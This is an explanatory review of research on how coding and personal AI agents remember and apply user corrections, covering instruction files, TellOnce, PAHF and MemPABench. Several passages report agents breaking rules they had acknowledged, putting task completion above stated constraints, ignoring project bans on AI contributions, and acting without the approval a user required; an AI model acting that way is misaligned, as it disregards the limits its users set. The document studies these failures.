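Shipped coding agents keep corrections as text in *instruction files*, which developers write and the agents read when a session starts, and in notes the agents write for themselves as they work.

Anthropic advises developers to add to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when they type a correction they also typed last session. This resembles the thermostat's two-adjustment rule, except that a person applies it. A CLAUDE.md file in the developer's home directory applies to all their projects, while one in a project's folder applies to everyone working on that project. A rule with a file pattern loads only when Claude works with matching files. OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement with files named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* also describes a temporary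 override file, which developers can delete to restore their usual guidance.

The notes take less work, but Claude decides which corrections to save, based on whether it thinks the information would be useful in a future conversation. By default, each code repository has its own folder of notes. If a developer says "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing code packages) in one project, the note won't apply to their other projects unless they also add it to their personal instruction file.

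GitHub Copilot stores facts about a repository, which its users share, separately from preferences, which apply to one person across repositories. In May, GitHub (2026) announced an update to the permission prompt that shows which kind of entry Copilot is about to store, so the developer can catch a wrong scope before the entry is saved. Copilot also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, which clears out stale corrections but could remove one that matters only at a quarterly release.

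Neither form guarantees that the agent will obey. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point, for anything that must always happen. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep mandatory rules in AGENTS.md rather than in the agent's notes, but AGENTS.md is also only text that the model reads.

### How TellOnce turns a correction into a rule

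TellOnce works around an existing agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, without changing its model. Zhou and colleagues designed it to handle a correction in five steps:

1. A language model reads the user's latest message by itself and looks for a possible correction. If it is unsure, it passes the message on.
2. A second model call reads the recent conversation. It works out what the user rejected, what they still accept and what lasting behavior they may want, and supports each point with exact quotations from the user's message.
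3. A third call compares this interpretation with the user's original words and the existing rules. It decides whether the request should last and where it applies, then keeps, revises, replaces or adds a rule.
4. TellOnce prepares a check for the rule, if it can build a reliable one.
5. At the start of each later turn, it selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent. It runs their checks as the agent works.

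The quotations keep TellOnce from inventing requirements. It can use the conversation to find out what "that" refers to, but it does not treat the agent's earlier suggestions as the user's wishes.

The wording of a request determines how long it lasts. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to one task, while "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a project rule the first time the user says it. Similarly, "this time" leaves an existing rule unchanged, and "from now on" changes it. If the user later adds an exception, TellOnce attaches it to the rule it modifies, so the library does not fill up with contradictory entries.

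When it isn't clear what a correction refers to, TellOnce retrieves up to five exact excerpts from the same session and tries once more before giving up on a lasting rule.

### Checking later work against the rule

One of the paper's examples begins with the request "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." Later, the agent edits a file containing code that retries a connection once and a comment explaining that an old proxy server closes idle connections. The edit fails the check if the agent keeps the retry but removes the reason, and passes if the comment gives the same reason in new words. The check does not apply to other projects, and the result is "unknown" if TellOnce has no record of the earlier comment.

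TellOnce uses ordinary code to check simple rules that apply everywhere, such as a word limit, and a language model to check rules that require interpretation. Before activating a check, it generates three to nine examples of compliance, violation and situations where the rule doesn't apply. Another model call labels these examples without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match the expected answers and the check judges every example correctly. After three failed attempts, TellOnce shows the rule to the agent as unchecked guidance. But if the rule's meaning is still ambiguous, the rule stays inactive and the agent never sees it.

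TellOnce can block an action before it happens, request a repair after a file has changed, or send back a draft reply. It requests at most three revisions for each user message. The agent can appeal once per reply by citing evidence that a judgment was wrong.

### Having a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents need such checks, using one user's history with coding agents. From 32 transcripts covering about two months, they extracted 142 records in which the agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of the records into test tasks with 29 preference checks, and used the other 123 to build TellOnce's rule library and a store of memories. The test tasks did not mention the preferences being tested. Six models attempted them with five kinds of help:

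| What the agent had | Preference checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scopes and checks | 70.1% |

Mem0 retrieved at most five memories per task, so it may have missed some of the right ones. But agents given every rule still failed 45% of the checks, and removing the irrelevant rules did not help. Therefore, finding the right rule was not the main difficulty.

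Zhou and colleagues call this the *access–compliance gap*. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then delivered work that broke it. In others, it treated the preference as secondary to finishing the task. A rule about debug files is easy to neglect this way because it matters only at the end, after many steps spent on something else. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) similarly found that an agent tended to follow a simple instruction less often as it wrote more code in a session. The size of the instruction file made no detectable difference within the tested range, although Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines.

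Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes. A language model attributed 36% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to lost context. Its labels matched experts' labels 72% of the time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that lost context is the less common cause.

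Even when coding agents have a rule's exact wording, they seem to add a step more readily than they abandon a task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI tools. When the experimenters quoted a rule requiring agents to disclose AI use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 77% of the time, up from 37% without the quotation. When they quoted a ban on AI contributions, three of the four agents never refused the work, and the fourth refused in 10% of runs.

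*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. Part of this split may come from sparse data, because about a quarter of the evaluated instructions applied to only one commit and so could score only 0% or 100%.

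Checks outside the model also helped in ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into such checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone. In the TellOnce diagnostic, the checked rules also had explicit scopes that the plain rules lacked, so checking alone does not explain the 16-point difference between the last two rows. The diagnostic also reflects one person's habits. Zhou and colleagues chose only preferences that had caused repeated friction, so the agents had no one-off corrections to misapply.

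### New tasks without further corrections

The diagnostic began with a finished set of rules. To test learning as well, Zhou and colleagues ran frozen-state tests, which allow no corrections once learning ends. If the user kept correcting the agent during the test, a good result might only show that it responds well to reminders.

The experiments used ClawArena, where agents work through long scenarios as new information arrives, and the travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions, corrected the agent on eight ClawArena scenarios and 30 travel tasks. The tests contained 474 questions from 16 new scenarios and 415 questions from 60 new travel tasks.

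The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference, averaged over the three users. PGMem, which links memories to a description of the user, was the best of the competing methods. The last three columns show results using the rules TellOnce had learned.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
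|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

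For the two GPT models, having the learned rules as text produced most of the improvement over no memory. Selecting the relevant rules improved results by another one to five points. For every model, checking and revision then reduced violations by another 15 or 16 points on ClawArena, but by at most three on MemoryArena. The access–compliance gap therefore varies a lot between kinds of work. The small differences on MemoryArena are uncertain because results for the three users often varied by more than those differences.

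Following preferences did not lower task performance much. TellOnce's task scores were within about 1.6 points of the strongest competing method in every setting. But it used extra model calls, and the other methods did not get the same amount of computation in the comparison.

A third test used SWE-Together, a set of real coding tasks in which the simulated user points out problems with the work instead of expressing personal tastes. TellOnce learned from 60 tasks, then attempted 49 new ones with its rules frozen. Before any new feedback, its first submissions scored 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 38.6 with Sol, compared with 36.4 and 37.0 without memory. So corrections about how to do a job well also carried over to later tasks, but only slightly.

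The user could still give feedback within each of these test tasks. After that feedback, TellOnce led by 0.6 points with Luna and 5.4 with Sol. These final scores are weaker evidence of learning across tasks, because they also depend on how well the agent used the new feedback.

The released TellOnce plugin intervenes less than the version used in the experiments. In Claude Code, for example, its language-model checks can raise an alert for a later turn but cannot send the current reply back. Users of the plugin may therefore see higher violation rates than those reported for the full system.

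### What the violation rate leaves out

The violation rate counts applicable preferences that the agent did not follow, so it mainly measures under-generalization. Suppose a user wants the agent to explain the tradeoffs whenever it recommends something. An agent that also explains tradeoffs when asked for a file name has over-generalized, but this adds no violation unless it breaks another preference. The mistake would not lower the task score either, as long as the file name was right.

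The near-100% rates without memory on ClawArena suggest that each simulated user had at least one preference that applied to almost every question and that agents don't satisfy by default. A system that applied such a preference everywhere would do very well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, similarly criticizes preference benchmarks in general for treating stronger preference-following as always better. This matters in practice because *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that follow stored preferences more also tend to over-apply them more. Pairing each test task with a similar one where the preference doesn't apply, as PairPref does, would help detect over-application.

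The most direct evidence about over-generalization in TellOnce comes from an appendix on rule selection. With 47 rules in the library, 85% of the rules TellOnce selected for a task applied to it, and TellOnce selected 93% of the rules that applied. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 70% and 80%. A long-term user would therefore see more irrelevant rules selected and more relevant ones missed as the library grew. An irrelevant rule does not always do harm, because the agent also sees the rule's conditions and an instruction to give the current request priority. The test used only 16 tasks, and the paper does not measure how often irrelevant rules changed the agent's work.

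Zhou and colleagues also used one model, GPT-6 Luna, to play the users, run TellOnce's checks and score the violations. The scorer was not shown which method had produced each answer, but if GPT-6 Luna misinterprets a preference, it may accept a bad answer during the check and then miss the same violation when scoring. This could exaggerate the benefit of checking, though it would not inflate the results of the conditions that provided rules only as text, because those ran no checks.

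### One-off instructions and simulated users

In the frozen-state tests on ClawArena and MemoryArena, the methods did not have to decide whether to keep a correction. When a simulated user's message combined a lasting preference with a correction to the current task, the experimenters passed only the sentences about the preference to long-term memory. This made the comparison between methods fairer, but it also meant that no method could make the mistake of storing the one-off correction.

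Zhou and colleagues tested that decision separately on 192 instructions. They took 24 behaviors that recurred in real corrections and expressed each in eight ways. Of these instructions, 48 applied only to the current task, and 24 described a reusable behavior without making clear what should trigger it. TellOnce stored none of these 72 as lasting rules. It stored 113 of the 120 instructions that should have lasted, and two model judges agreed that it had captured the meaning faithfully in 105.

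Even if the 72 cases were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. More seriously, the researchers built the intended duration into the wording. The result shows that a model can recognize phrases such as "for this refactor only", but it doesn't show that the model can tell what someone meant by "no, use the other library". The judges in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* also agreed much more often about invented scenarios than about real messages.

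Results also varied by model. In a repeat of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 postponed a decision on only 18 of the 24 instructions with an unclear trigger, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B postponed all of them.

To validate the simulated users, the team compared their behavior with the histories of five AI researchers. These included 357 moments when a researcher had corrected an agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher had not. The simulator issued a correction in 95% of the moments with a human correction and made none in 94% of the others. But its corrections identified the same preference as the human labels in only 67% of the moments with a human correction.

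Corrections made up nearly half of this sample, so false alarms look less important than they would be in ordinary use. If a real person corrected one response in 20, a simulator with the same accuracy would make more than half its corrections at moments when that person would have stayed silent. TellOnce and the methods it was compared with may therefore have received more corrections in the experiments than a real user would provide.

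The team could also use the researchers' histories to better test what TellOnce keeps. They could run TellOnce's first three steps on the 357 real corrections and ask the researchers which ones they had meant to last, and where.

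## Personal agents over months: different settings and changed minds

An agent that helps one person for months will eventually receive a correction that conflicts with something in its memory. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give the example of Kate, whose robot has stored that her favorite drink is Coke. One day she says she is sleepy and asks for a drink, and the robot brings her a Coke. In the paper, Kate then explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. If she had said only "I'd rather have tea", the robot could have understood her in three ways:

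| What Kate meant | Change to the memory | Next time she is sleepy | Next time she is wide awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception: tea just this once | None | Coke | Coke |
| A rule for another setting: tea when sleepy | Keep Coke, add tea for when she is sleepy | Tea | Coke |
| A change of mind: tea from now on | Replace Coke with tea | Tea | Tea |

Two more occasions, one when Kate is sleepy and one when she isn't, would be enough to tell these apart, provided she corrected every wrong drink. Until then, the robot has to guess or ask.

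An agent should replace the old entry only when the user has changed their mind. *LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) uses the term *temporary overwrite* for the error of letting a passing instruction replace a lasting fact. Keeping both entries avoids that loss but leaves the agent with a contradiction. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each memory with its evidence, scope and status. The model can record that an order for oat milk applies to one delivery, and it can keep an old preference on record, marked as superseded. Agents with these records did better than agents with other memory systems on two benchmarks of changing preferences. The researchers attribute the gain in answering questions mainly to training the model to pick out what each request needs. Correct labels also depend on the model understanding the correction, which is the hard part in Kate's case.

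### Asking before, learning after

Liang and colleagues call their method PAHF, after the paper's title. It lets an agent learn both from questions it asks before acting and from corrections it receives afterwards:

1. The agent searches its memory for notes relevant to the request.
2. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks the user and stores what it learns.
3. It acts.
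4. If the user corrects the result, a language model judges whether the correction contains personal information. If so, the agent summarizes it as a note. It merges this with the most similar existing note if the two are close enough, and otherwise adds a new one.

Kate's robot uses both kinds of feedback. On the first day it has no notes, so it asks for her favorite drink and learns that it is Coke. On the second day it over-generalizes by bringing Coke when she is sleepy, and she corrects it, so it adds a rule that she wants tea when sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again and the robot brings tea, but she now prefers coffee when sleepy. The robot had no reason to ask, because its memory already seemed to cover the situation.

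One of the paper's prompts has a model judge whether a correction signals a change of mind. The prompt lists cues such as "used to like X, but..." and specifies "no" as the answer for conditional preferences, such as liking something when tired. None of the published prompts has a model judge whether a correction applies only once.

A user's answer to an agent's question can also be a one-off fix. In another example from the paper, a user wants "that drink" in the top drawer when there are two drinks on the counter. The agent asks which one, and the user answers "Pepsi". The answer settles that task but reveals nothing about the user's tastes. To keep the answer out of memory, the agent relies on a filter that checks for personal information, not for how long the information should hold.

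### Why PAHF uses both kinds of feedback

Liang and colleagues support the design with a mathematical argument. Suppose the agent handles T tasks and the user's preferences change at most K times. A fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, meaning even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.

When a user's preferences change but their requests are never ambiguous, an agent that ignores corrections can't detect the change. In the proof, one change comes at a random time, and everything the agent sees is the same before and after it. The best it can do is switch behavior halfway through, which still produces about T/4 mistakes on average over T tasks, or 25 in 100. An agent that updates after each correction makes at most one mistake per change.

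If a user's preferences never change but their requests are sometimes ambiguous, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to γT when the agent asks no questions. If each question has m possible answers, and any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, then after k questions the probability is at most 1/mᵏ.

An agent that uses both kinds of feedback therefore has

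expected mistakes ≤ K + γT / mᵏ

This is also a limit on the agent's *regret*, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with an agent that always knows the user's current preferences. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 30 of them ambiguous, the user changes their mind twice, and each question has three possible answers. The limit is then 2 + 30/3 = 12 mistakes if the agent asks one question per ambiguous task, and 2 + 30/9, or about 5, if it asks two.

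The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that the agent can always find a question that divides the possibilities well, and that one correction reveals the right action until the next change. Exceptions break the last assumption. If Kate wants tea just once, the model has to treat this as two changes, one to tea and one back to Coke. The agent wrongly brings Coke that day and tea the next, whereas an agent that recognized the exception would make only the first mistake. For someone who makes many exceptions, these may account for most of K.

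The argument that questions are necessary is weaker than the one for corrections. It treats γ as fixed, but an agent that learned from corrections would find fewer tasks ambiguous over time. The limit also counts only wrong actions, not any annoyance that questions cause the user.

### Tests with a complete change of preferences

The researchers tested PAHF on two kinds of task, with language models playing the users. In the object-handling tasks, 40 simulated users asked for things like a favorite drink, and the agent chose among four written actions. One user, Alex, usually wanted black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shopping tasks, 20 simulated users wanted products such as a laptop or a camera. The agent chose one of three products or none, and a product was right only if the user accepted all its listed features. A fixed program, not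 a language model, checked each purchase and named the feature that was wrong.

Both tests had four phases. The agent learned from feedback in phase 1 and faced new tasks without feedback in phase 2. Phase 3 repeated the tasks from phase 1 after the users' preferences had changed, and the agent could learn again. Phase 4 tested the new preferences without feedback, so phases 2 and 4 were frozen-state tests. Each phase had 1,200 object-handling tasks and 900 shopping tasks.

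The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents got right in the two test phases. The agents used GPT-4o, which is now long out of date.

| Agent | Objects, before the change | Objects, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Learns from questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
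| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In object handling, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory after the user's preferences changed. Once it had a confident note about a preference, it saw no ambiguity, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the old preference. In shopping, it improved after the change but still did worse than the agents that learned from corrections.

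Adding questions to corrections improved the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. With the newer GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gain was 0.8 to 2.3 points. Questions helped more during phase 1, when agents that asked them made fewer mistakes from the first round. So questions mainly spared users some wrong drinks and purchases while the agent was learning, and added little to what it had learned by the end.

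The tests made changes of mind easier to recognize than they would be in ordinary life. The object-handling users reversed the reasoning behind all their preferences at once. Alex, for example, went from wanting rest when drowsy to wanting an energy drink. In one sample dialogue, the user says they have "completely flipped" their preferences. No user asked for a one-time exception, so an agent that treated every conflict with an old note as a change of mind would have done well in phase 3.

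Updating can also remove too much. In the same dialogue, the agent's summary of the user, Avery, first listed herbal tea as the favorite drink and iced tea for when Avery was thirsty. After Avery switched to coffee, the summary mentioned only coffee. The agent may have left out the iced tea preference because the task didn't need it, or it may have lost it when merging the notes.

### Four months with one assistant

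The user preferences in PAHF are about what users get. People also have preferences about how an assistant helps them, such as whether it asks before sending a message. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark for these preferences in which the right behavior at work may be wrong in private life.

MemPABench has four simulated users and 14 preferences, each with two or three options. The options for autonomy, for example, are that the agent asks before every change, acts alone on routine matters only, or acts alone on everything. For each preference, a user has one choice for work and one for private life, which makes 28 choices per user and 112 in total. The work and private choices differ in 18 of the 56 pairs.

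Each user goes through 99 sessions, spread over four months of a fictional life. In 94 sessions, the agent works on a task with tools such as email and a calendar, and the user reacts to how it behaves. For example, when an agent sent a work text without asking, User B replied that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." In each of the other five sessions, which are prewritten, the agent's usual behavior has a bad consequence that leads the user to change one preference.

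The tests use copies of the agent's memory, and nothing that happens in a test carries over to later sessions. At a set point in each test, the agent has to declare which option it is choosing, so the researchers can score the choice separately from the reply. They use three measures:

- **Preference selection accuracy** is the percentage of all choices that are right at the end of the four months.
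- **Context sensitivity** covers only the 18 pairs in which the user wants different things at work and in private. The agent must get both right.
- **Preference evolution tracking** covers only the 20 preferences that changed. The agent must be right both before and after the change.

As with paired situations in PairPref, an agent that always behaves the same way scores zero on the last two measures. The table gives averages over four models, in percent:

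| What the agent had | All choices | Both settings | Before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| A memory file | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Search of past messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| The right option, given in the prompt | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Choosing at random would get 45.2% of choices right. Only the memory file clearly improved on having no memory, by 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). A language model condenses older conversations into this file, and the agent reads all of it every time. The next three systems in the table search their stores for entries similar to the user's latest message, and none of them helped.

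These systems often stored a preference but didn't retrieve it. In one case, User B had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted at work. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but only the file gave it to the agent when a similar decision came up. The search of past messages returned the old reminder without the complaint about it. In a larger sample, the three search systems supplied a preference that applied to the decision in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. A request to book a flight resembles earlier talk of flights much more than a complaint about being interrupted.

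### One errand at a time, everywhere

The memory file more than doubled the score for tracking changes but did not help the agent tell work from private life. The score on that measure was lower with the file, 14.4% against 21.8%, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −17.1 to +1.4 points. There is firmer evidence that agents carried preferences from one setting into the other, which happened in 26.9% of the pairs with the file and 6.0% without memory. This count excludes the model's usual choices, so its defaults don't explain the result.

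For example, User B wanted the agent to handle several topics together, both at work and in private. Then the agent handled three private errands in one reply, and a cheap overnight flight stayed unbooked. User B told it to "work on just the first item and keep the rest waiting." User B had changed their mind about private errands but still wanted work topics handled together.

The model that maintained the file put the one-at-a-time rule under a general heading. When User B later corrected the agent in a work session, the model recorded the correction only as an exception for closely related items. In the work test, three of the four models then chose one topic at a time in all three repeats. Without memory, all four models dealt with all the topics together in at least 93% of their choices, so they would almost certainly have made the right choice at work.

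An agent that reads the whole file sees the rule about errands when it needs it, but also sees it during work. An entry such as "private errands: one at a time; work: everything together" would probably have prevented the mistake. Writing the newest rule over the old one is correct when someone has changed their mind and wrong when they have two standing preferences, which may explain why the file did better with changes. Even so, agents with the file failed on about three-quarters of the changed preferences.

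### Locating the failure

The first and last rows of the table help show where agents fail. Agents with no memory show what each model does by default. In what Li and colleagues call the *Oracle* condition, agents receive the right option in the prompt, so they don't have to learn or find anything.

If an agent chooses wrongly even when told the answer, the problem is in choosing. If it chooses correctly but its reply doesn't match, the problem is in carrying out the preference. If it succeeds when told the answer but fails with its own memory, the problem is in learning, storing or finding the preference. Agents that were told the answer chose correctly 99% of the time, so nearly all the wrong choices with memory came from learning, storing or finding the preference. The researchers could then check the memory stores and the agent's input to see whether the preference was missing from memory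 or was there but not found.

Giving the agent only the option that applies now also removes a decision that a real assistant has to make. An assistant with separate rules for work and private life must decide which one to use. A further test could give the agent both rules, clearly labeled. If it chose correctly, better notes would be enough to stop preferences from spreading from one setting to another.

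Agents that chose the right option did not always follow it. For five of the 30 options tested, agents that knew the answer and chose correctly gave a good enough reply only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25. The five included keeping answers short and leaving out the reasoning. One agent chose to leave out its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Coding agents similarly broke rules that were in front of them, so better memory alone won't fix this failure.

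### Four users from television

Li and colleagues based their users on characters from the first three seasons of *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. These characters have detailed lives and behave fairly consistently, and the episodes show how each reacts to long explanations or unwanted help. The researchers changed the names and places so that a model couldn't recognize the characters. This worked, as models given the disguised profiles guessed the users' preferences barely better than chance.

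But how a sitcom character treats colleagues is indirect evidence of what anyone wants from an AI assistant. Writers also exaggerate such characters for comic effect, so the characters' preferences may be unusually strong. The scripts clearly supported 53 of the 112 preferences, including 27 of 28 for User A but only five each for Users C and D. The other 59 needed human review, and the researchers chose 25 of those themselves.

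Four people are too few to estimate how much a memory file would help users in general. Averaged over the models, the memory file improved the choices by about 20 points for User A but by less than five for Users C and D. The interval of 3.9 to 15.6 reflects variation among these four users' preferences and doesn't account for how other people might differ.

The simulated users also taught more clearly than most real people would. Their instructions were to respond whenever the agent showed the behavior in question, whether they liked or disliked it. Two people who read a sample of the sessions could identify the preference in 99.3% of them. Real users often say nothing about behavior they dislike, so memory systems may do worse with them. Like the users in the PAHF tests, these users never made a one-off exception. Both benchmarks test whether an agent can handle a rule for another setting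 and a change of mind, but neither tests whether it can leave its memory unchanged when a correction applies only once.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that can't tell what a correction means could ask. Asking is worthwhile if the probability of acting wrongly without asking, multiplied by the harm from the mistake, is greater than the harm from the interruption. This assumes that the answer would prevent the mistake.

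The PAHF results roughly show how that balance shifts. The object-handling agent was wrong in about 68% of tasks without memory and about 30% after learning. If an interruption bothers the user a third as much as a wrong drink does, asking every time is worthwhile at first but not after learning. Liang and colleagues limited the agent to one question per task to reflect this annoyance, but they didn't measure it.

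Ideally, an agent should ask only about the tasks it would get wrong, but its confidence doesn't reliably show which those are. The agent that learned only from questions stopped asking just when its notes had become outdated. An agent might do better to ask when a correction conflicts with its memory, or when it is about to use a private preference at work for the first time. After Kate's correction, it could ask, "Just now, or whenever you're sleepy?" The answer would help on every later occasion, so it could justify an interruption that getting a single drink right would not. Neither study tested questions about how widely a correction should apply.

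People also differ in how much they want an agent to ask. One of the 14 preferences in MemPABench is how the agent should handle missing information. It can fill the gaps with sensible guesses, ask for everything at once, or ask for one thing at a time. In one test, User D, who preferred to answer one question at a time, wanted a calendar entry for dropping off some prints. The agent guessed the arrival time, and User D objected that it should have asked. A user who prefers sensible guesses would have found that question unnecessary.

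Earlier research that Li and colleagues review suggests that the quality of the question matters. People using search systems were most satisfied when they answered a useful question, but they rated sessions with a poor question below sessions with no question. In another study, approving each of an agent's actions took more effort and did not increase trust. When an agent posted in a group chat on people's behalf, they trusted it more if it asked only about sensitive messages than if it asked about every message.

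An agent could also learn how often each person wants to be asked. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that chooses whether an agent should ask, look something up or answer directly. It starts from a default that includes a fixed penalty for each choice, then adjusts to the user's reactions. In tests, it improved the match with users' preferences but had no clear effect on task success. The program also chose how to use memory and how to phrase replies, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from asking at better moments.
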